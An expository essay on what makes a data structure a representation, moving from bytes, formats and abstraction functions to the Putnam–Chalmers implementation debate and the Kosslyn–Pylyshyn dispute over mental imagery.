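# What makes a data structure a representation

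## Content, format and data structure

A data structure is an arrangement of items in a computer's memory, together with rules for reaching and changing them. A representation is something that is about something else, as a map is about a town. The two notions are distinct, even when applied to the smallest piece of memory that a program can address. They are easy to confuse because computers use data structures to represent things, and many psychologists and philosophers think that minds do something similar.

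A computer stores everything as bits, each in one of two states written as 0 and 1, and eight bits make a byte. Someone who reads the byte 01000001 as a binary numeral, in which the places from right to left count ones, twos, fours and so on up to 128, gets 64 + 1, or 65. Someone who reads it as text gets the capital letter A under ASCII, the character code that Cerf (1969), in *ASCII format for Network Interchange*, suggested for traffic between the computers of an early network. Someone who reads it as a strip of eight dots, with 0 for white and 1 for black, gets a white strip with black dots in the second and last places.

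Nothing in a byte determines how it should be read. *Binary and Data Representation*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, states that "bits have no inherent meaning" and gives the byte 01011010 as an example. A text editor displays it as the letter Z, while a simple graphics program that assigns a colour to each pair of bits draws it as two orange cells and two blue ones. The University of Western Australia's *On the interpretation of data* explains that 32 bits may likewise be four characters, an integer, two shorter integers, a number with a fractional part, a memory address or a processor instruction.

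Programmers often store a label next to a byte to mark it as a letter, but the label consists of more bits, and some program has to treat those bits as a label. In the programming language C, the programmer declares in advance what type of thing a variable will hold. This declaration determines how the program handles the byte, but it is part of the program, and the byte would be the same without it.

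Adding one to 01000001 gives 01000010. If the byte was a number, 65 has become 66; if it was a letter, A has become B; if it was a strip of dots, the last black dot has moved one place to the left. Because the circuit does the same thing in each case, misreading a byte is a familiar source of bugs. A Sonoma State University textbook warns that 00110010 is the character "2" in ASCII but the number 50 in binary. A programmer who forgets this and adds two such bytes will get 100, the ASCII code for the letter "d".

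### The terms

A representation's content is what it expresses or shows, and so what it can be right or wrong about. The number 65 is right or wrong only when it stands for something, such as the number of guests at a wedding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes a representation as an object with semantic properties, including content, reference and truth conditions.

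The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, count as part of the vehicle only the physical features to which an interpreter or a system is sensitive. In a paper map, these are the printed shapes and colours, but not the type of paper. In a computer, the relevant feature is which of two ranges a voltage falls into, not its exact value.

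An adding machine illustrates the difference between vehicle and content. *How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2013) describes a device whose physical states someone can map onto numbers so that entering the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes the device to enter the state for *n* + *m*. The physical states are the vehicles, and only they have causal effects inside the machine. The numbers are their contents.

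A data structure is an organised collection of vehicles. Paul Black, who compiled a dictionary of algorithms and data structures for the US standards institute NIST, defines it as an organisation of information that serves efficiency or "conceptual unity", such as the name and address of one person. He adds that most data structures come with procedures to search them, insert items or rebalance them, and that these procedures maintain the structure's properties. Such procedures are operations, which read, compare or change what is in the structure. The type of data structure depends on the rules for using it as well as its layout. For example, a row of three numbers is a stack if a program may only take out the number that went in last, and a queue if it may only take out the one that went in first.

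Format is how a vehicle is organised for processing, as distinct from what it is about. A table is one format and a list of sentences is another. The term is close in meaning to "data structure", and the two differ mostly in who uses them. Programmers choose a data structure, while psychologists try to find out what format a brain already uses.

### One plan in several formats, one table with several contents

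Six pupils sit in two rows of three. From left to right, the front row is Chloe, Ana and Dev, and the back row is Ben, Fay and Eli. A teacher can store this as a table with two rows, three columns and a name in each cell. She can also write it out in sentences such as "Ana sits in the front row, between Chloe and Dev". Or she can store it as a graph, which in programming is a set of points with links between them. This graph needs six points, one for each pupil, and seven links, four labelled "immediately left of" and three labelled "immediately in front of". The teacher could rebuild the other two versions from any one of these, because all three have the same content in different formats.

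The same data structure can also have different contents, or none. Suppose the teacher replaces the pupils' names with their numbers in the class register, which is in alphabetical order. The table now has 3, 1, 4 in its top row and 2, 6, 5 in its bottom row. A meteorologist might have an identical table that records the millimetres of rain that fell on two towns over three days. A programmer might have one too, made of random digits that she generated to test a piece of software, and hers is about nothing. A procedure that averages the top row runs in all three cases and returns about 2.7. For the meteorologist, that is the mean daily rainfall in one of the towns. For the teacher, it is not any pupil's number, and for the programmer, it is only a sign that the software works.

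A format is neutral about content in that someone can know that something is a table without knowing what it is about, or whether it is about anything. The same may be true in brains. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. Researchers named them after places, but Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani cite evidence that the same system also serves tasks that concern "distance" between abstract concepts. They find this unsurprising because a network of mutually activating cells suits any task about points in a space of relations, whether or not that space is physical.

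A format leaves the subject matter open, but it restricts what a user can record about that subject. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani say only that different vehicles can "often" carry the same content, and they doubt that a photograph of a politician has the same content as a verbal description of her face. Some formats also cannot hold certain facts about a subject that they otherwise handle well. The table of names, for example, has no cell for the fact that Ana sits next to either Ben or Dev. Bobrow (1975), in *Dimensions of Representation*, made a related observation about position. A store can contain the fact that A is to the left of B without any fact about where either of them is, but a store that records positions on a grid has to give each of them a position.

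A more principled objection is that some philosophers define formats by their contents. For Christopher Peacocke, as Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani report, a representation has an analogue format if it represents magnitudes. On this definition, format and content cannot vary independently. That has an awkward result for data structures, though it does not refute the definition. Rainfall is a magnitude and a place in the class register is not, so the two identical tables would differ in format even though every procedure treats them alike. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani instead define a format by the transformations that its vehicles can undergo, so the two tables have the same format.

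### What a format makes explicit

The same content can be put into several formats, and the choice matters because each format makes different facts explicit. David Marr, who studied vision as a problem in information processing, illustrated this with numerals. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman. The Arabic numeral makes explicit how the number breaks up into powers of ten (three tens and seven ones), and the binary numeral makes explicit how it breaks up into powers of two (32 + 4 + 1). Both facts hold regardless of notation, but the reader has to work out whichever one the numeral doesn't make explicit. For example, it is easy to see that 100 is a power of ten in Arabic notation, but hard to see it in the binary form, 1100100. Recognizing 64 as a power of two takes a little arithmetic unless it is written in binary, as 1000000.

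Multiplication is harder in Roman notation than in Arabic. To multiply 37 by 24 in Arabic notation, a schoolchild multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. This takes four small products, and the columns show which are tens and which are hundreds. The answer is 888. In Roman notation, the problem is XXXVII times XXIV. There are no columns, so the obvious method is to multiply each of the six symbols in one numeral by each of the four in the other, remember that the I before the V is subtracted, and combine the results into DCCCLXXXVIII. Marr thought Roman numerals made addition awkward too, which seems a little harsh. To add XXII and XV, one can pool the symbols and put them in order to get XXXVII, without knowing any table of sums.

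Whether something is "explicit" therefore depends on the procedures available to whoever or whatever uses it. Programmers choose encodings on the same principle. *Bits and Bytes*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the mapping from things to bit strings as "in a sense" arbitrary, with the choice between mappings depending on the operations the programmer wants to support.

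Bobrow stored a scene containing one black square, tilted so that a diagonal is horizontal, in three ways. The first was a matrix of nine rows and ten columns, with a 1 wherever the scene is dark and a 0 elsewhere. The second was a single unit, attached to one point on a grid, that lists the object's features: square, size 4, black, orientation 45. The third was a network of the square, its sides and the coordinates of their endpoints. The feature list gives the size directly, whereas a program has to count cells in the matrix to find it. But the matrix makes empty space explicit, since a 0 guarantees that nothing dark is at that spot. The feature list gives only the point where the square is attached. If a program moves two squares to neighbouring points, they may overlap in a way that real objects could not, and the grid will not show it.

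Psychologists and biologists use differences of this kind to guess at formats they cannot inspect. Female baboons keep track of a ranking of families and a ranking within each family, and they adjust quickly when these change. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani take up the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's proposal that the animals store the hierarchy in something like a tree diagram. If they stored it in something like sentences, one female's rise would require a separate correction for each female she now outranked. In a tree, moving one branch changes all her relations at once. The evidence for this proposal is behavioural, and no one has found such a tree in a baboon's neurons, but the example shows that when the content is already settled, a claim about format can help explain how quickly the animals adjust.

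### Two questions in one word

Marr called a system like the Roman numerals a "representation", meaning a formal scheme of symbols, with rules for combining them, that makes certain information explicit. This is roughly a format, and the Roman numerals would be one even if nobody ever counted anything with them. When a philosopher asks whether a pattern of brain activity is a representation, she is usually using the word differently, to ask whether the pattern is about anything.

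Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, distinguished two problems. The Problem of Representations, in the plural, is to find out which things in a mind do the representing and how to characterise them. Orthodox computationalists answer that they are symbolic data structures. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple processors, answer that they are levels of activation or strengths of connection. The Problem of Representation, in the singular, is to say what makes any of these things represent. Cummins observed that orthodox computationalism does not address this second problem. Its claim that thinking consists of operations on data structures can be entirely right and still not explain why a data structure means something.

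Cummins also distinguished what gives a thing any meaning at all from what gives it the particular meaning it has. The table of random digits raises the first question, and the byte raises the second, because it has too many possible readings and nothing determines which is correct.

Researchers in artificial intelligence encountered the same gap in engineering. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) argued that a semantic net, a network of labelled links that stores facts, is a representation, while a graph is only a data structure, even though programmers always use graphs to build semantic nets. They attributed the difference to the net's correspondence with the world, which constrains the net. For example, a graph may contain cycles, but the parent links in a net of family relations cannot form one, because nobody is her own ancestor.

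In *Representation of Knowledge*, Barr and Davidson (1980) defined a representation of knowledge as a data structure combined with procedures that interpret it and that can lead a program to behave knowledgeably. They wrote that a data structure is not knowledge any more than an encyclopedia is, because without a reader a book is just ink on paper. Their definition therefore requires more than a correspondence between the data structure and what it describes. An accurate net of somebody's family, in a machine with no procedure for consulting it, has that correspondence but does not meet their definition.

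Correspondence alone seems too weak to make a data structure a representation. The programmer's random digits correspond perfectly to the seating plan, with the same six digits in the same six cells, but they are not about the pupils. Egan writes that "mappings are cheap", and most philosophers who believe in mental representation therefore require a stronger relation between a vehicle and its content. Egan denies that there is such a relation. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies describe her 2025 book as realist about vehicles and pragmatic about content, and they say the two positions fit together uneasily.

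Whether a structure represents at all is the harder of the two questions, and the most promising way to approach it is through format. The seating plan and the random digits have the same cells and the same entries, so whatever makes one of them about the pupils must come from outside the arrangement. It could come from an interpretation, from the operations that people or programs perform on the structure, or from how they use the results. Format determines which operations are available and which features of the structure they can detect. A difference that no operation can detect, such as the exact voltage behind a 1, cannot help guide what the system does.

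## How an interpretation gives a data structure its meaning

A data structure can stand for something because somebody has decided how to read it. Programmers can write down such a decision exactly, using a method that Hoare (1972) offered in *Proof of correctness of data representations* as a way to simplify proofs that programs work. Suppose a program needs a set of letters. The machine has no sets, so the programmer builds one out of something the machine can store, such as a string of characters. A proof then has to connect what the program does to the string with what should happen to the set.

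The account consists of a stored structure, a well-formedness condition, and an abstraction function. A stored structure must meet the condition to stand for anything, and the function maps each well-formed structure to the abstract value it stands for. An abstract value is something like a set or a number, considered apart from how any machine stores it. MIT's lecture notes *Representation Invariants* (2005) call such values "a figment of our imagination", but they are what the programmer wants to think about.

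*Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) illustrates the well-formedness condition with a bank account that consists of a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance. The balance must equal the total deposits minus the total withdrawals. If the deposits come to 100, the withdrawals to 30 and the balance to 80, the three items do not stand for any account. In a passage Meyer quotes, Hoare let each operation assume the condition holds when it starts and required it to make sure the condition holds when it finishes. The operation may break the condition in between. For example, a withdrawal has to change both the balance and a list, and when it has changed only one of them, the stored items briefly do not stand for any account. Programmers call the condition a "representation invariant" because it holds before and after every operation.

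### A set of letters stored as a string

Unlike a set, a string has an order and can contain the same letter twice. MIT's course reading *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2020) works through several ways to interpret a string as a set. The simplest abstraction function, A, maps a string to the set of letters that occur in it, so A("ab") and A("ba") are both {a, b}. The two strings differ in the machine's memory but stand for the same set. As Meyer points out, one abstract value may have many implementations, so the function runs from strings to sets and there is no function in the other direction.

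An abstraction function can also ignore some of the stored items. *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (Shaw, 2025) describes a stack that a program stores as a row of cells and a number that shows how many are in use. If the cells hold 7, 3 and 9 and the number is 2, the structure stands for a stack of 7 and 3. The 9 is still in memory, but it is not part of the stack.

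Whether "aab" stands for anything depends on the well-formedness condition. It stands for {a, b} if the programmer allows any string, but for nothing if she forbids repeated letters. She might instead allow repeats but require alphabetical order, so that a procedure can find letters faster by looking in the middle of the string and ruling out half of it at once. Under that condition, "aab" is well-formed and "ba" is not.

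A different abstraction function maps the same strings to different sets. The 2020 reading suggests taking the letters two at a time and treating each pair as the ends of a range, so the string "ac" stands for {a, b, c}. For this to work, the string must have an even number of letters, in alphabetical order.

| String | Listed letters, no repeats | Listed letters, any string | Listed letters, alphabetical order | Pairs as ranges |
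|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| "ba" | {a, b} | {a, b} | nothing | nothing |
| "aab" | nothing | {a, b} | {a, b} | nothing |
| "ac" | {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} |
| "acgg" | nothing | {a, c, g} | {a, c, g} | {a, b, c, g} |

Someone who knew that the program uses strings to stand for sets of letters would still not know which column to use. According to MIT's 2020 reading, people often mistakenly think that the choice of strings and sets determines this.

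### When an operation respects the interpretation

To show that a program handles sets, the programmer also has to show that its operations on strings match operations on sets. Let r be any well-formed string, f the procedure that changes the string, and F the change that she wants to make to the set. The procedure is correct if f(r) is well-formed and

A(f(r)) = F(A(r)).

This means that changing the string and then interpreting it gives the same set as interpreting the string and then changing the set. Shaw divides the programmer's proof into three theorems: the procedure does what it should to the string, the string is ready for the procedure whenever the set is ready for the corresponding operation, and the right result for the string guarantees the right result for the set.

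Suppose the programmer forbids repeats, and her insertion procedure adds a letter to the end of the string only if the letter isn't already there. Inserting c into "ab" gives "abc", which stands for {a, b, c}, the same set we get by adding c to {a, b}. Inserting a into "ab" doesn't change the string, and adding a to {a, b} doesn't change the set. These are the only two cases, so the equation holds for every string without repeats, and no insertion can create a repeat.

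To remove a letter, a procedure can search from the left, delete the first match and stop. Removing a from "ba", which stands for {a, b}, leaves "b", which stands for {b}, the correct result. But if the programmer allows repeats and keeps the same procedure, removing a from "aab" leaves "ab", which stands for {a, b} instead of {b}. MIT's 2005 notes avoid this with a procedure that deletes every match.

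A program can keep all its strings well-formed and still be wrong. The University of Washington's *Abstraction Functions* (2014) describes an insertion procedure that encrypts each letter before storing it. If the encryption turns a into q, inserting a into an empty string produces "q". This string has no repeats, but it stands for the set {q} instead of {a}.

Operations can therefore be evidence against an interpretation. In an exercise in MIT's 2020 reading, three programmers write procedures for a set of letters stored as a string, without agreeing on how to read the string. The first programmer's insert procedure adds a letter to the end, even if it is already there. The second's remove procedure deletes only the first match. The third's membership test reads the string as ranges. If a user inserts a and then c into an empty string, the string becomes "ac", which the test reads as the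 range from a to c, so it reports that b is in the set. Each procedure is correct under at least one interpretation in the table, but none of those interpretations makes all three correct.

### Who interprets a mind?

In the MIT course, programmers write the abstraction function as a comment. The machine ignores comments, so deleting this one would not change how the program runs, though it might mislead the next person who had to repair it. Nobody has written comments for a brain, and if brain states needed a reader to give them content, the reader's own states would need another reader, and so on. A theory of mental content therefore has to explain how brain states can have an interpretation without anyone to interpret them.

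Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his 1989 book, approaches the problem through adding machines. Addition relates numbers, but numbers are not physical things, so they can't be inside a machine. What the machine does is turn a sequence of button presses (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) into a display. Call this function g, and let I be an interpretation that takes button presses to pairs of numbers and displays to numbers. The machine adds if, for every sequence of presses x,

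I(g(x)) = +(I(x)).

This is the programmer's equation, with I in place of A and addition in place of F. But a programmer chooses A first and then tests her procedures against it, while Cummins starts with the machine and looks for an interpretation that makes the equation true. If there is one, the machine's states represent numbers, and he thinks no "further fact" is necessary. He compares this to archaeologists digging up an ancient adding machine. They can turn the handle, but they won't know how to use the machine until they find an interpretation under which it adds.

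On this view, a sign can have one meaning in a machine and another to the people who use it. Suppose someone crosses the wires of the machine's display so that it swaps 5 and 7. A user who enters 2 + 3 will see a 7 and complain that the display is scrambled. Cummins argues that this complaint makes sense only if the displayed 7 means five in the machine, whatever it means to the user. Similarly, he says that if a programmer names a symbol "K-clubs" in a bridge-playing program, but the program is a complete failure, the symbol does not represent the king of clubs in that program. She might be able to correct this by repairing the procedures, without changing the data structure.

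Egan's adding machine likewise requires only that a suitable mapping from its states to numbers exists, so nobody has to carry out the interpretation. This avoids the regress of readers but creates another problem, because there are a great many mappings.

### Mappings for almost anything

Cummins says that an interpretation must be "direct", which means roughly that the machine, rather than the interpreter, does the computation. Someone could interpret an adding machine as multiplying by reading its display as 4 after 2 + 2 and as 3 after 1 + 3. The display shows 4 both times, so she has to ignore it and do the multiplication herself, which Cummins calls cheating. He admits that he cannot define directness. He also considers an interpretation that matches the usual one except that a display of 5 stands for Richard Nixon. The equation still holds if one redefines addition so that 2 and 3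 make Nixon. Cummins thinks that this function is obviously "cooked up", but he has no general account of what is wrong with it.

Hilary Putnam took the problem much further in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument in order to rebut it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, which one can call "on" and "off". He argues that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements this automaton:

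1. Radiation from its surroundings constantly affects the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes, and call the range of states that the rock passes through in each minute s1, s2 and so on up to s7.
3. Let "on" correspond to being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let "off" correspond to being in s2, s4 or s6.
4. Under this mapping, the rock alternates between "on" and "off" for seven minutes, just as the automaton does.

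The same method can make the rock represent a set of letters. Its states in the first minute can stand for the empty set, those in the second for {a}, those in the third for {a, b} and those in the fourth for {b}. Under this interpretation, the rock's changes of state count as inserting a, inserting b and removing a, and the programmer's equation holds at each step. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. If these arguments are right, a string in a computer represents a set of letters only in the sense in which a rock does.

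Max Newman had found a related problem 60 years earlier, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell held that people know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. Newman explained that two systems have the same structure if someone can pair off their members so that a relation holds in one system exactly when its counterpart holds in the other. His example was a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between the dots for any two people who know each other. He pointed out that any collection of things has every structure that its number of members allows, because a relation can be any list of pairs. Someone who learns that some relation gives the world a certain structure therefore learns only how many things there are.

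Six spoons in a drawer have the same structure as the graph of the seating plan. We can pair each pupil with a spoon and define two relations between spoons. The first holds when one spoon's pupil sits immediately to the left of the other's, and the second holds when one spoon's pupil sits immediately in front of the other's. Under these relations, the graph matches the spoons as well as it matches the pupils.

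Newman considered the objection that a list of pairs isn't a real relation. He imagined four objects named a, α, β and γ, with the first linked to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure, and it is more than a list, although it is trivial. A defender of Russell would therefore have to exclude trivial relations too, and Newman saw no way to do that when all anyone knows about a relation is which things it connects. His solution was to give up the claim that people know only structure and accept that they know at least one relation directly. The map of acquaintances avoids the problem because the person who drew it decided that a line stands for acquaintance, so the map is wrong if a line joins two strangers.

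### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers objects to Putnam that the rock matches only what the automaton did on one occasion, while the automaton's rules also determine what it would have done in other circumstances. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither "on" nor "off". And if an automaton has further states that don't come up during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. A mapping must therefore cover counterfactual transitions, the ones that would have happened if things had gone differently. Many people's first objection to Putnam is that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" is not a natural state for a rock to be in. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

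The rock that stood for a set of letters fails this test. It stood for {a} in the second minute and {a, b} in the third. If a user had wanted to insert c instead of b, the rock would have had to go into a state that stands for {a, c}, but it doesn't respond to commands.

Chalmers concedes that this requirement is still too weak for automata that receive no input. An object can meet the requirement if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's states with the dial in its actual position correspond to the states the automaton went through. Any states the automaton never reached can correspond to states the clock would have gone through with the dial in another position. Most physical systems contain something that can serve as a dial, such as the marks on a rock. Chalmers responds that automata without input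 are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other.

Including input makes the requirement much harder to meet, but it is still too easy. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, there is a mapping under which it implements the second, including the second's counterfactual transitions. Chalmers calls this result "quite counterintuitive".

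His solution is to use automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require. This requirement suits data structures, which also have parts. Suppose a program stores sets of the letters from a to f as six bits, one for each letter, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. There are 64 possible sets and 12 commands, since a user can insert or remove any of the six letters. A physical system that implements this program must have a separate region for each letter and be able to make all 768 of the resulting transitions, which a rock or a wall cannot do.

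In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop replied to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, about the series of states that a program goes through in a limited time. Whatever this implies about minds, one series of states seems insufficient to make a data structure represent a set of letters. A programmer who asks whether six bits represent {a, b} wants to know what would happen if a user gave any of the 12 commands, even though the user will give at most one of them next.

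Even a system that makes all 768 transitions has more than one interpretation. Someone could read 0 as present and 1 as absent, and treat every command to insert a letter as a command to remove it. The equation would still hold in every case. Chalmers says there will generally be further restrictions on how the system's inputs and outputs correspond to the automaton's, but he does not say what they are.

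What the bits are about is even less settled. The letters from a to f are the initials of the six pupils in the seating plan, so the teacher could use the bits to record who is at school. An electrician could use them to record which of six lamps are on. The 768 transitions are the same in both cases. Egan gives an example from neuroscience. In Shadmehr and Wise's theory of how people reach for things, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A mariner who knows where her ship and a buried treasure are in relation to her home port can do the same subtraction to set a course. We could use Chalmers's conditions to show that a circuit in the brain subtracts one position from another, but not that the positions are those of a hand and its target.

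This gap remains because Chalmers's conditions require the parts of the vehicles to affect one another in the right pattern, but don't apply to the pupils, the lamps or the spoons. They therefore don't solve Newman's problem of which relations the structure is supposed to match. Cummins accepts this. He argues that a robot will be just as good at picking up trash whether its states simulate its surroundings or a function on numbers with the same structure, and that we can still explain what a machine does even if its states represent anything that shares their structure. Other philosophers look for something that ties a structure to one subject, such as the way a system exploits the match between them, while Egan treats content as a gloss that theorists add. The teacher, though, needs her bits to be about the pupils, because if Ana goes home and nobody removes the letter a, the register will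 be wrong even though every operation is still correct.

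## Operations and the question of when an array is a picture

In the seating plan, unlike in the six attendance bits, a relation between cells stands for a relation between pupils. Ana's name is between Chloe's and Dev's because Ana sits between them. Aaron Sloman, in *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975), called a representation analogical if its parts stand for parts of a thing and the relations between its parts correspond to relations within that thing. On a map, dots stand for towns, and the distance between two dots stands for the distance between the towns. The map doesn't need a symbol for "north of" because the positions of the dots show which town is north of which.

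Sloman contrasted these with Fregean representations, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, who analysed much of language as the application of functions to arguments. The phrase "the city 53 miles north of Brighton" applies a function, "the city 53 miles north of", to the argument "Brighton", and it denotes London. The word "Brighton" is part of the phrase, but Brighton is not part of London, and nothing in the phrase corresponds to London's streets or boroughs. The phrase instead matches a procedure for finding London, in which you start at Brighton, go 53 miles north and see which city you are in. Similarly, "63 − 24" shows how to work out 39 but has no structure in common with it.

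Sloman denied that this distinction is the same as the one between pictures and words, or the one between continuous and discrete symbols. A list of guests in order of arrival is analogical, although it is discrete and has only one dimension. Some sentences are partly analogical too. "She shot him and kissed him" differs in meaning from "She kissed him and shot him" because the order of the verbs stands for the order of the events. The correspondence can also vary within a single representation. In a perspective drawing, equal angles on the paper may stand for different angles in the scene.

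The two kinds behave differently when someone changes them. In "My uncle is in the garden", a writer can replace "uncle" with "elephant" and leave the other words alone. In a painting of the garden, the elephant has a different outline from the uncle and hides different things, so the painter has to alter the background as well. Sloman argued in 1971 that such restrictions help with solving problems because they leave fewer possible changes to consider. By 1975 he was less enthusiastic. Someone who starts in room A and moves back and forth between rooms A and B will be in room B after 377 moves, and it is easier to work this out by noticing that 377 is odd than by simulating the moves.

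He also conceded that it is "not enough" for a computer to contain a data structure that we can describe as analogical. The program must have procedures that use its analogical features. Suppose two programs store the same list of guests in order of arrival. The first only checks whether a name is on the list, so it would work equally well if someone shuffled the names. The second uses the order to find out who arrived just before Fay, by reading the name before hers, so shuffling the list would make its answers wrong.

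Conversely, suitable procedures can make Fregean sentences work analogically. Sloman's example was a set of assertions such as "a is taller than b", "b is taller than c" and "c is taller than d", each stored with pointers (memory addresses) to the others that mention the same people. To check whether c comes between b and d, a program can start at b and follow the pointers in one direction. Each assertion is Fregean, but the program uses the chain of pointers as an analogical representation of the order. Sloman thought that a program could also store a two-dimensional array as assertions about the value at each pair of coordinates and use them analogically, provided that it had a good index to them.

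### One grid stored three ways

Take an image with three rows and four columns, all white except for a black cell at each end of the middle row. If (n, m) is the cell in column n and row m, the black cells are (1, 2) and (4, 2). A program has to start at the black cell on the left and scan right until it finds another.

Suppose first that the program stores the image as a two-dimensional array. Computer memory is a single series of numbered locations, so the rows go one after another. If the first cell is at location 100, cell (n, m) is at location

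100 + 4(m − 1) + (n − 1).

The scan starts at location 104. The program repeatedly adds 1 to n and reads the next location, finding white at 105, white at 106 and black at 107. Locations 103 and 104 are also next to each other in memory, but they hold (4, 1) and (1, 2), which are on opposite sides of the image. The program doesn't treat them as neighbours, because it stops when n reaches 4.

The program could instead store twelve assertions, such as "the value at (4, 2) is black", in no particular order. It adds 1 to n as before, but now it has to search for the assertions about (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in turn. Each search reads 6.5 assertions on average, so the scan takes about 19.5 readings. With an index that gives the location of each assertion from its coordinates, the scan takes three. The index could be the formula for the array.

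In the third version, each cell is a node that contains a colour and pointers to its neighbours above, below, left and right. No node contains its coordinates. The program starts at one black cell and follows the "right" pointer three times to reach the other.

All three programs pass over the same two white cells in the same order, and all of them would take longer if the black cells were farther apart. They differ when the program already has the location of the target cell and does not need to check the ones in between.

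| How the program stores the image | Items read while scanning from (1, 2) to (4, 2) | Items read if the program wants only (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Array | 3 | 1 |
| Assertions without an index | 19.5 on average | 6.5 on average |
| Assertions with an index | 3 | 1 |
| Nodes with pointers, starting at (1, 2) | 3 | 3 |

Only the program with pointers has to go through the intermediate cells. Programs that use the array or the assertions can skip them, and then the distance between the black cells makes no difference.

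### Kosslyn's display screen

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn used arrays to explain how people picture things in their minds. He compared a mental image to the display a computer produces on a cathode-ray tube. On this model, a person who imagines a dog uses information in long-term memory to create a temporary pattern, and other processes inspect the pattern and recognise part of it as, say, an ear.

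Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) turned the model into a computer program. It draws an image by filling in cells of a matrix, which stands for a "visual buffer" that people also use when they see. The program's long-term files store the shape of an object as a set of points, each with an angle and a distance from a centre. The program can change these numbers to draw the object larger, somewhere else or at a different angle. Other files contain facts, for example that a chair's cushion goes on its seat. To add a cushion, the program searches the matrix for the pattern of points that makes up a seat and draws the cushion there. To scan an image, it moves the points across the matrix until the part it wants is in the centre, where the image is sharpest.

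In *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* (1978), Kosslyn claimed that mental images occur in a medium that is equivalent to a space with coordinates because of how the mind accesses its locations. He did not think that people have screens in their heads. His "perfect example" was an array in a computer's memory. The memory contains no physical matrix, but the way a program retrieves the cells makes it sensible to talk about adjacency and distance. Psychologists and philosophers call this a functional space, meaning a set of locations that counts as spatial because of how something uses them rather than where they are.

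Kosslyn illustrated the difference between images and sentences with a ball on a box. The formula ON(BOX, BALL) has a separate symbol for the relation. An image has no such symbol, and the relation appears only when both objects are present. This is close to the distinction drawn by Sloman, whom Kosslyn cited. Kosslyn's model also seemed to explain why people generally take longer to scan between parts of a mental image that are farther apart.

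The grid supports only part of Kosslyn's claim about retrieval. A program can find a cell's neighbour in an array by adding 1 to a coordinate, so adjacency comes from how the program reaches the cells. But a computer ordinarily retrieves any cell in one step, whatever cell it read before. Measured by retrieval time alone, every cell would be equally far from every other. Distance affects retrieval time only if the program also has a scanning procedure.

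### Pylyshyn's objection

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought this problem was fatal. In *Mental imagery* (2002), he argued that properties such as adjacency and distance belong to the way we think about a matrix, not to the matrix itself. We see cells (1, 2) and (2, 2) as neighbours because we are used to drawing matrices as tables and naming the cells with pairs of numbers. Nothing in a matrix requires a program to read the cells in a particular order either.

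A theorist who wants a model to take longer to scan longer distances therefore has to stipulate that certain cells count as being between two others and that a scan must visit them on the way. A physical surface needs no such stipulation, because anything that crosses it has to pass through the places in between, and the time it takes is the distance divided by the speed.

Once the theorist has stated the scanning rule separately, she can add it to any other format. Pylyshyn imagined a model that stores an image as a set of sentences in which every place has a name. The theorist also lists the names and requires any scan from one place to another to pass through the names between them on the list. Pylyshyn admitted that this model is ad hoc, but thought a matrix with a scanning rule is no less so.

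Both models would have a principled basis if they simulated a real spatial display, because their rules would then describe how things move on a surface. But then the explanation would come from the surface, and the theorist would be committed to a literal picture in the brain. Pylyshyn concluded that "functional space" means either a real space or a symbolic model of one, and that any other use of the term is a metaphor.

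The grid supports what he said about matrices. We could put the twelve cells in random locations and give the program a table of where each one is, and the scan would run as before. The assertions also let a program scan through the same cells in the same order. Kosslyn's program isn't limited to small steps either. It can also "blink", erasing the image and redrawing it in a new position, and the time for a blink need not depend on the distance. Kosslyn and colleagues gave two reasons to expect small steps. One large step might overshoot, and it would probably distort the image more. These reasons are sensible, so the constraint isn't arbitrary, but they concern the procedures that move the points and don't follow from storing the points in a matrix.

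The comparison with a list of sentences is weaker evidence against functional space than it seems. Johnson-Laird, in *The "thoughtless imagery" controversy* (1979), pointed out that a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes a single string of symbols, can carry out any exactly specified procedure. Any adequate theory of a mental process could therefore run on a string of symbols. Sentences can imitate a matrix because they can imitate anything a psychologist might propose, so the imitation doesn't count against the matrix in particular. Johnson-Laird added that two representations may differ only in their function. For example, a list in computer science can be data for one procedure and also a procedure itself.

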